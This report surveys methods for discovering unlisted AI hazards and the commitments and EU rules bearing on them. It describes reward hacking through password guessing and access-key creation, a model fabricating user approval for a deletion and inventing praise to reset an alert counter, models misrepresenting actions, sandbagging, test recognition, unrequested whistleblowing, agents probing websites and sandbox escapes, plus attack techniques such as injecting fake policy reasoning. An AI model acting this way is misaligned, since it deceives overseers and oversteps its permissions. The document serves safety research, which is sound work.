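In an open-ended session, people use the model as they like and report whatever worries them. Testers discovered GPT-4o's imitation of its users this way. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that some of its campaigns look for known violations, while others explore areas where it has no clear policy. Exploratory campaigns are suited to finding unlisted hazards because testers can report a problem without showing that it breaks a rule. OpenAI also warned that testers will need more expertise to judge the answers of more capable models. Few people can tell whether a new protein is dangerous, for example.

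Staff can also explore by reading records of what a model has done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some training tasks in which the model had to use a simulated computer that opened on a login screen, but nobody had given it a password. Staff who read the records noticed that training was rewarding the model for guessing common passwords and, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys.

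They then built a test with different tasks. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to break into the system in about 20% of runs. Anthropic went on to check all its computer-use tasks. About half either rewarded cheating or made it easy, so the company removed them from future training until it could improve them.

Anthropic had tested new tasks for such loopholes, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find them. Reading the records revealed a behaviour that those checks had missed. Still, staff were trying to get better at detecting reward hacking at the time, so they had more reason to notice a model cheating its way past a login screen than one that was too agreeable.

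### Contests that reward new flaws

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it opened a $500,000 contest the same day to find flaws in the smaller one. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries.

The rules of OpenAI's red-teaming challenge were much looser than those of its bounty for answers to five biology questions. Participants could report any previously unreported flaw. But Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that OpenAI named the kinds of flaw it wanted: reward hacking, deception, deliberate underperformance on tests, misuse of tools, and manipulation of the model's reasoning. These are ways a model can go wrong rather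 than particular harms, so a participant could look for deception in medicine or in banking.

Several teams have described what they found:

- Holistic AI (2025) was one of ten winning teams and received $50,000. Ten awards of that size would use up the whole fund. With University College London, it compared attacks on the model alone with attacks on the model working as an agent.
- Another team added text to a user's request that resembled the model's own reasoning about a policy, although the policy was invented. ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, reports that the model treated this text much like its own reasoning, and that the attack also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini.
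- A team that MCML places in the top 20 studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model reasoning about its rules.
- The jury gave an honourable mention to work on a model that underperforms when it senses a test, according to its author, ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

All of this work is useful, but Holistic AI's comparison helps most in finding unlisted hazards because it changed the test conditions, and some behaviour appears only when a model works as an agent. The invented policy is a good example of an attack that a developer might not think of, but it and the work on safeguards mainly provide new triggers. Underperformance on tests was already on OpenAI's list of interests.

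A contest for unreported flaws also gives nobody a reason to submit a hazard that researchers know well but the developer doesn't test for, as was the case with delusions. Weedon points out that the contest did not emphasise harmful relationships with chatbots, and asks whether developers are neglecting problems they already know about. A developer could avoid this by also paying for evidence that a known problem is worse than its tests indicate.

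The contest came too late to affect the release. OpenAI could use the results to improve later models, but it could not fix copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. According to CSET, an earlier contest at the DEF CON hacking conference asked participants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off jailbreaks. A developer could run a contest like that before release, though it would have to give many strangers access to an unfinished model.

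### Automated auditors

An automated auditor can hold far more conversations than any group of testers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces one that anyone can use. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation and what to try.
2. A model called the auditor plays the user and invents whatever the situation requires, such as company files or an email system.
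3. The auditor talks to the target model over many turns. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
4. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on a set of dimensions such as deception or self-preservation. Researchers read the transcripts that look most interesting.

The first version came with 111 seed instructions and 36 dimensions. Under one instruction, the auditor had to communicate only with up and down arrows. Under another, it had to play a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them, which could reveal whether a model encourages delusions.

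Anthropic ran the seeds on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. They sometimes did so even when the instructions made clear that the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A test that used only serious crimes would have missed these reports of harmless acts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and reported a pattern in which xAI's Grok 4 did something nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. Researchers found it by reading transcripts that had scored high for deception.

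In a third version of Petri, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so that researchers could adjust each one, and connected the tool to Bloom, which studies one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

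Anthropic runs a much larger audit for its own releases. Its audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 situations, up from 2,300 sessions and 1,150 situations in an earlier audit that *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises. Some of the situations are exploratory, designed to elicit surprising rather than harmful behaviour.

The automated judge scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions, including encouragement of a user's delusions, whatever the transcript's subject. It therefore checks even a session about weapons for such encouragement, which a busy biologist might forget to do. This breadth is probably its greatest advantage over a human expert, since adding another dimension takes little extra work.

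But people choose both the situations and the dimensions. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify. Anthropic said in 2025 that models were good at producing variations on a seed but not particularly strong at inventing strategies from scratch. Models have improved a lot since then, yet Anthropic's list of situations was still largely handwritten in September 2026. The company had also added situations about escaping from a test environment after models caused real incidents, so even this broad list is partly based on hazards that have already appeared.

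Two things make the list less restrictive. Petri's judge has a catch-all dimension for anything that may need attention, which lets it score unexpected behaviour. Anthropic also advises people who write seeds to start with a wide range of ideas, including implausible ones, drawn from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues.

Anthropic lists seven likely blind spots in its audit. For example, most sessions are in English, and few last very long. When a situation calls for several AI agents, the investigator usually plays the others, which may not reproduce how real agents affect each other. An audit like this could include a teammate who cheats, but it would be a poor way to learn whether cheating spreads through a network of 256 agents.

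### When the model recognises a test

An audit that searches widely still misses behaviour that a model shows only when it does not recognise a test. Petri 2.0 addressed this by rewriting seed instructions and adding a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

Anthropic made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with ordinary material, but some models then missed them altogether. If an opportunity is too obvious, the audit may measure only how well the model behaves in tests, but it may measure nothing if the model doesn't notice the opportunity.

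Auditors can also use material from real products. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. They scored how hard audits were to distinguish from real use, and in audits for reward hacking the score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits, at least for this behaviour. However, even the improved audits were usually distinguishable from real use.

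### Agents that look for one behaviour

An investigator agent usually starts from one behaviour and looks for situations that produce it, whereas an auditor like Petri covers many situations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains such agents on a written description of the behaviour. In an example from *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on this work, the behaviour was encouraging users to harm themselves. The agent wrote a message in the voice of an anxious, depressed user, and the model Qwen replied by advising the user to cut their skin.

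Training an agent to find very rare harmful replies is difficult. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply to a prompt once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that tries the prompt 1,000 times will almost certainly never see that reply, so it gets no reward and learns nothing.

Transluce's solution is to have a separate model, called the proposal model, write harmful replies. The agent measures the target's probability of giving such a reply to each prompt. If rewording the prompt raises the probability from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, the agent gets a higher reward, even though the target has not produced the reply. The calculation gives a lower bound on how often the target gives harmful replies, which Transluce calls the propensity bound. It is a lower bound because the target may give other harmful replies that the proposal model never writes.

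The agent needs access to the target's probabilities, which is easy to get with a model that anyone can download. Transluce used versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. An outside evaluator with only a chat window could not run this calculation on a commercial model.

The agent still starts from a description of a behaviour, so it finds new routes to a hazard that someone has named. Researchers have also tried giving investigators less information. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 kinds of unusual behaviour, and measures whether an agent can identify the hidden behaviour. A judge accepts only an answer that captures the core of the behaviour.

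This is much closer to a search for an unlisted hazard, because nobody tells the agent what the behaviour is. But at least one version of the instructions states that a planted behaviour exists and that the agent must find it. A real tester has no such assurance and has to decide when to stop looking. A planted behaviour may also be more distinct than one that arises by accident.

### Attackers with a reward for variety

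Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves because once an attacking model finds a trick that works, it can earn the same reward by using it again. If the model is rewarded only for new attacks, it can keep producing new ones that don't work.

In OpenAI's 2024 method, a language model first suggests specific goals within a subject that staff have chosen. For illegal advice, these might include how to steal a car. An attacking model then tries to get the target to meet each goal, and its reward depends on both whether it succeeds and how much the attack differs from earlier ones. OpenAI reports that the method produced much more diverse attacks that were still effective.

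The model can generate goals that staff had not thought of, but all of them concern illegal advice. The attacker also searches for answers that OpenAI's software can already recognise as bad. Rewarding variety therefore helps most with finding new ways to trigger known harms. To find unlisted hazards this way, a developer would have to reward different kinds of harm, which requires some way to recognise a harm that nobody has described.

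*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary questions that make a model violate its character specification, a document describing how it should behave. An invented example of such a category would be requests for financial advice from people who have recently lost a relative. A developer learns more from a category like this than from a single strange prompt, because real users will ask questions that fall into it. The method still needs the specification to decide what counts as a violation, though a specification about honesty or respect can cover many harms that a list of weapons would leave out.

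### Amplifying what training changed

It's also possible to search for side effects of training without describing any behaviour first. Goodfire, an AI research company, compares a model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a product. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes the word more likely. Goodfire exaggerates the change in each score:

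amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Here α sets how much to exaggerate. In an invented example with only two possible words, suppose post-training raises the score of a harmful word from 1 to 2, while a harmless word stays at 6. The harmful word then has a probability of about 1.8%. With α set to 3, its score becomes 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and its probability rises to about 27%. A tester would see the problem in a few attempts instead of dozens.

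The calculation needs only two versions of the model and some prompts, not a list of hazards. But the prompts have to touch on the right subject, and a person or another model has to recognise that the exaggerated answer is bad. The method cannot reveal a problem that was equally present before post-training. It can also make a tendency look important when the ordinary model would almost never show it, so testers have to check their findings on that model. Goodfire described its results as preliminary.

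### Grouping real conversations

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, groups users' conversations by topic. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title for each group. Staff see the groups and their sizes without having to read the private conversations.

With these methods, nobody has to choose the topics in advance. In one case, Anthropic found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time would have let them all through. A red-teamer could not have found this network before release because it did not exist yet.

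Grouping by topic is less reliable for finding harm that depends on how the model replies. A group called "conversations about consciousness" could contain thousands of harmless discussions and a few in which the model encouraged someone's delusion. To find those few, staff have to choose to investigate that group and examine the replies as well as the topics, and they do this after the model has been released to the public.

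A developer can get some of the benefits earlier by watching how its own staff use a new model. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, Anthropic ran an automated review of internal use. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user approving the deletion. In another, the model was counting alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a person whose name it had made up had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter.

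Probably no one would have put that second behaviour on a list. Both kinds were rare. Anthropic found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and harmless but erratic behaviour in fewer than 0.001%. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have only about a one in three chance of appearing at all in 4,100 independent test sessions. Anthropic's auditors make bad behaviour more likely to appear by creating situations that invite it, but someone has to think of those situations. Internal use is also a biased sample, since people at an AI company probably ask for a lot of code and seldom talk to an unreleased model because they are lonely.

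Outsiders can't see this traffic. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, offer a partial substitute. They take the beginning of a real coding session and have an auditor continue it towards a chosen behaviour. Across 900 audits, models mentioned the possibility of a test no more often than in the real sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's login details, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat a question about a problem as an instruction to fix it. Developers had first noticed this general kind of overeagerness when monitoring internal use, which suggested what to audit for. The audits then made it possible to compare models.

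Public records can also help. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that Transluce examined thousands of requests to urlquery.net, a web security service, and found AI agents probing websites for weaknesses during ordinary data searches. Nobody had told the agents to attack. But outsiders who find behaviour this way may not know which model was responsible. Transluce's *Research* page lists some later cases in which both the model and its operator are unknown.

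### Red cells

A red cell tries to imagine threats rather than test a system. The CIA set one up just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which its ordinary analysts had failed to prevent. Its job was to question accepted views and write short papers about possibilities that other analysts might dismiss.

An AI red cell would need a few people with different backgrounds and some information about what models can do. They might write that a chatbot with a memory could draw lonely people into delusions, or that agents could learn to cheat from one another. They could do this before the model existed, and without the access that developers are reluctant to give outsiders. Such a group might produce papers like Østergaard's 2023 editorial on chatbots and delusions.

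A red cell can propose a risk category, but it cannot show that a particular model encourages delusions, for example, or how often. A developer with a long list of imagined threats would therefore still have to choose which ones to test. OpenAI's release process still had no test for emotional attachment long after the company had written about the risk, which suggests that imagining a hazard is sometimes easier than testing for it.

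No frontier developer or government appears to have announced a standing red cell for AI. The nearest equivalents include temporary efforts, such as OpenAI's two-day workshop on biological threats, and parts of other methods, such as the brainstorming that precedes new Petri seeds. A permanent group could keep returning to hazards that a developer had put aside, but it would need enough independence to raise concerns that the people responsible for the release may not welcome.

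### The costs of a wider search

Searching more widely produces more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 4,100 audit sessions contain a serious new problem. The judge flags nine of them and misses one, but it also flags 2% of the other 4,090, or about 82. Staff then have 91 transcripts to read, of which only about one in ten contains a real problem. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 23 hours. A large developer can spare that time, but a long agent transcript can take far more than 15 minutes to read.

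Anthropic found that Petri's judge model sometimes went against its instructions and marked a transcript as misaligned, apparently because the transcript contained something else worth noticing. Adding scoring dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped, since the judge could use those instead. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that judgements by models can be wrong or misleading, and introduces a tool that lets reviewers check them against the transcript. Automated audits still need human work. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, the part that used Anthropic's auditing agent took the most labour.

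Judges may also share the blind spots of the models they assess. To limit bias in Petri's first results, Anthropic used five models from three companies as auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations. It still found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own developer. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, an earlier Claude model was the judge, and the same model and a helpful-only version of it were the investigators. These models could overlook a habit that all Claude models share.

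Comparing models is also difficult because the scores depend on which situations the developer tests. Suppose a model deceives users half the time when it has a reason to, and 10% of the test situations give it one. It will deceive users in 5% of all sessions. If the developer doubles the share of such situations, the figure becomes 10%, although the model is the same. Anthropic calls the frequency of relevant seeds "largely arbitrary" for this reason, and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. A developer that wants comparable results therefore needs a fixed list of seeds. It could keep one set for comparison and use another, constantly changing set for discovery.

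Someone also has to decide whether an odd behaviour matters. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner called it a borderline case, and Anthropic rated it as low severity because the model hid nothing, changed nothing outside the test and was only trying to finish its task. Those reasons are sensible, but the same facts could worry someone thinking about what a more capable model might reach.

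Developers make most of these judgements about their own models. OpenAI began publishing more of the evidence in September 2026, starting with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour found during training and testing. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in one case an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal limits. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Transluce's staff spend six weeks in its offices reviewing the scope and quality of its alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will examine how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Because the review covers scope, Transluce can ask what OpenAI has left out of the tests as well as whether the scores are accurate.

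## Company commitments and laws on looking for unlisted hazards

Much of developers' open-ended searching for unlisted hazards is voluntary, so a company can cut it when a launch is close. A written commitment would make it harder to drop, and a legal duty would make it harder still.

### What twelve companies promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks the frameworks of twelve companies for commitments to look for unlisted hazards. The study was done for SaferAI, a research organisation, and first appeared in December 2025. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that a company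 "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10% on processes for identifying unknown risks. Amazon and the AI company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a deliberate search for a new category of risk. Nine companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they had left others out.

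Every company also scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to revise its risk models. No framework committed the company to considering a new finding when deciding what to test next, even if a biologist happened to notice a model encouraging delusions.

The study sets a deliberately ambitious standard, so low scores are common. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51% overall but at most 10% for identifying unknown risks.

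Meta is a partial exception. It scored 50% on a separate criterion, finding new risks after release, because it holds regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops. It scored 75% for its plans to add its findings, including entirely new areas of risk, to its assessments. Stelling and colleagues note that this process starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, which is a demanding condition for a hazard nobody has described yet.

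The study's main limitation is that it scores companies' written commitments rather than their actions. It gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended red-teaming the company described in 2022, because that work might have been a discontinued experiment. OpenAI asked GPT-4o's testers to explore new risks, though its framework included no commitment to do so. xAI, by contrast, had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores are therefore a good guide to what outsiders could hold each company to, but they don't reliably show which company searches hardest for unlisted hazards.

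Several companies have revised their frameworks since the study, which scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for choosing threat models. That would probably raise its score for explaining what it leaves out, but publishing criteria does not require searching for hazards nobody has considered. Google DeepMind writes that it keeps looking for further areas of risk, which might earn 10% on the study's scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the study did not score, would probably do no better.

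### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice is firmer because companies that sign it commit to open-ended testing, not just to considering it. Under Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, their evaluations must include such testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

The same sentence states that the testing is meant to improve understanding of "the systemic risk". Measure 3.2 is part of Commitment 3, under which developers analyse each risk they have already identified. A developer could apparently comply by letting biologists explore freely within biological weapons and security specialists within cyberattack, without asking anyone to look for other risks.

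Such testing could still reveal new pathways inside a listed category, but finding that a model encourages delusions would not help the developer assess weapons risks. Encouraging delusions also fits poorly under harmful manipulation. The Code defines that category as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which a chatbot that agrees too readily with one lonely person isn't obviously doing.

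Measure 3.2 could be read more broadly, because its wording isn't conclusive and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that keeps the Code effective and "future-proof". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could argue that testers who find a serious danger outside their category should not ignore it.

### How a finding could reach the list

A finding from open-ended testing could still lead a developer to add a risk, through other parts of the Code:

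| Part of the Code | When it applies | How a new hazard could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1, identifying risks | Before release and at each later full assessment | The developer must consider relevant information about this model and similar ones |
| Measure 7.6, updating the report on a model | When the case for release is seriously undermined, and usually every six months for the most capable models | The developer must repeat the full assessment, including identification |
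| Measure 1.3, reviewing the framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate | The developer must ask whether its processes suit its models' risks |
| Commitment 9, reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days of learning of serious harm to someone's health, or 10 days for a death | Reports feed into the list of possible risks |

Measure 2.1 is the most direct route for adding an unlisted hazard, but developers identify risks before analysing them, so open-ended testing produces its findings after the list exists. The Code requires developers to widen or repeat their assessment in response to lighter tests, monitoring and incidents, and to identify risks again if they judge a known risk unacceptable. It contains no equally explicit instruction for an unexpected finding under Measure 3.2. Before release, the developer largely decides whether to reopen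 the list, though it should take the finding into account when compiling the list for its next model.

Incident reporting doesn't depend on predefined risk categories. Serious harm to one person's mental health is enough to require a report if the model led to it, directly or indirectly. A developer could therefore learn that its model encourages delusions even if no tester had looked for this, but only after someone had been badly hurt.

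Whichever route a finding takes, the developer must still decide whether the risk is systemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks only risks that the company can measure, but the Code allows more flexibility for systemic risks outside the four specified ones. If a developer can't define suitable measurable tiers for such a risk, it may use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer therefore can't justify leaving out a new hazard because it lacks a good benchmark.

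### How OpenAI and METR word the commitment

OpenAI doesn't mention open-ended testing in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its evaluations test "the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". OpenAI describes red-teaming by human experts as extra evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, and says it "may" ask outside experts for help.

An unexpected hazard could still be added to OpenAI's list, since the company's general risk assessment draws on internal research and "signals", and its incident process accepts reports from employees, users and the press. But only the Safety Advisory Group and certain senior staff, such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel, are named as able to propose changes to the framework, so a tester would have to persuade one of them. The unpublished full version, which goes to the AI Office, may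 contain more about open-ended testing.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that companies can adapt, gives an example of a fuller commitment. The April 2025 version has a section on exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming. The company would bring in experts and lay people from civil society, academia, security research and affected communities, and let them look freely for unexpected failures and new kinds of risk. If the people affected weren't available, the company would find suitable representatives.

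Under the template, the company would then analyse the findings for systemic risk, add them to its risk assessments, use them to improve later tests, include them in its report on the model, and share them with authorities where appropriate. Exploratory tests could be less rigorous than others, provided that the company labelled them as preliminary, followed them up with better tests and didn't rely on them alone to call a risk acceptable. This allowance is sensible because a tester who has just noticed something odd can't be expected to have a validated benchmark for it.

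Even this section sets no minimum number of days or testers and no deadline for a decision on a finding, so a company could adopt it in full and assign one person for an afternoon.

METR had based the section on the third draft of the Code and removed it in August, when it rewrote the template to follow the final text (METR, 2025). The new summary still mentioned open-ended testing, but the list of evaluation methods did not. In November, METR added open-ended testing to that list, next to question sets and benchmarks, but did not restore the separate section or its steps for using the findings. METR was probably following the final Code, which covers open-ended testing in part of one sentence. It warned in November that the template was not what it would recommend in the absence of regulation, so the deletion doesn't mean that METR thinks such testing is unimportant.

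### What the AI Office can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. As CSET points out, the Act is vague about how to do this, and the Code supplies the detail. A developer that signed the Code and skipped open-ended testing would break its commitment, but the AI Office would have to show that it had breached the Act to justify a fine.

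The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to find out whether a developer did any open-ended testing. Forcing the developer to look beyond its listed risks would be harder, because the developer could defend the narrow reading of Measure 3.2.

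The AI Office could also add to the list more directly. Under Measure 2.1, developers must consider relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel that advises it sends them or publishes. If the Office warned that chatbots were encouraging delusions, every signatory would have to consider that risk. But someone at the Office has to notice the problem first. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety staff of 100.

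California's law instead holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give existing commitments some force, but they may discourage new ones. A company that stops open-ended testing after 20 days might be fined if it had committed to 30, but not if it had made no commitment.

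Developers must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public usually gets a system card instead. Some cards describe open-ended testing. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers an automated audit with situations designed to elicit surprising behaviour. But a card like this doesn't show what the company told the Office about open-ended testing for each systemic risk, or whether the Office considered the testing enough.

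### Whether anyone could audit the search

A duty to find unknown hazards may seem impossible to audit. If a developer reports finding nothing, an inspector has no complete list of hazards to check the result against. A developer that searched well but missed a hazard would look the same as one that barely tried. Punishing every miss would be unfair and might discourage developers from recording vague suspicions that could later count against them.

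The objection is right about results, but a regulator could still check the effort. Financial auditors similarly examine a company's controls without expecting them to catch every fraud. For open-ended testing, an inspector could look at four things:

| What to check | Useful evidence | How a company could pass with a poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days that testers spent on subjects they chose themselves | Schedule the days after deciding to launch |
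| Staff | The testers' fields, experience and instructions | Hire only people who know the listed hazards |
| Access | The versions, tools and records that testers could use | Provide a chat window without memory or past conversations |
| Follow-up | Every report that fitted no category, with the decision and the reason | Dismiss each report with the same standard sentence |

The Code already requires some of this evidence. Developers must tell the AI Office what access and other resources their own testers and outside evaluators had, and supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, or more if the Office asks. An inspector could use these to check whether "open-ended" sessions had in fact covered the usual questions about viruses.

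Follow-up on unclassified reports is harder to check. Developers must report all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, but they make the first judgement about relevance. A developer that dismissed a report of delusions as a matter of tone could leave it out in good faith. A log of every unclassified report would solve this problem with little extra work, since the testers have already written the reports. Such a log would have let an inspector see how OpenAI handled its staff's remarks that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt off.

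Outside evaluators provide another check, but all twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Under the Code, developers must usually give some independent evaluators free access after release, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators, too, are there to study listed risks, but an unexpected finding would be harder for developers to suppress.

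A regulator could also test, to some extent, how well a search for unlisted hazards works. It could have a developer train odd behaviours into copies of a model, as researchers did for *AuditBench*, and give the copies to testers who didn't know about the behaviours. Missing eight of ten would show that the search was weak, but finding eight would be only moderately reassuring, because people can only plant behaviours they have already thought of.
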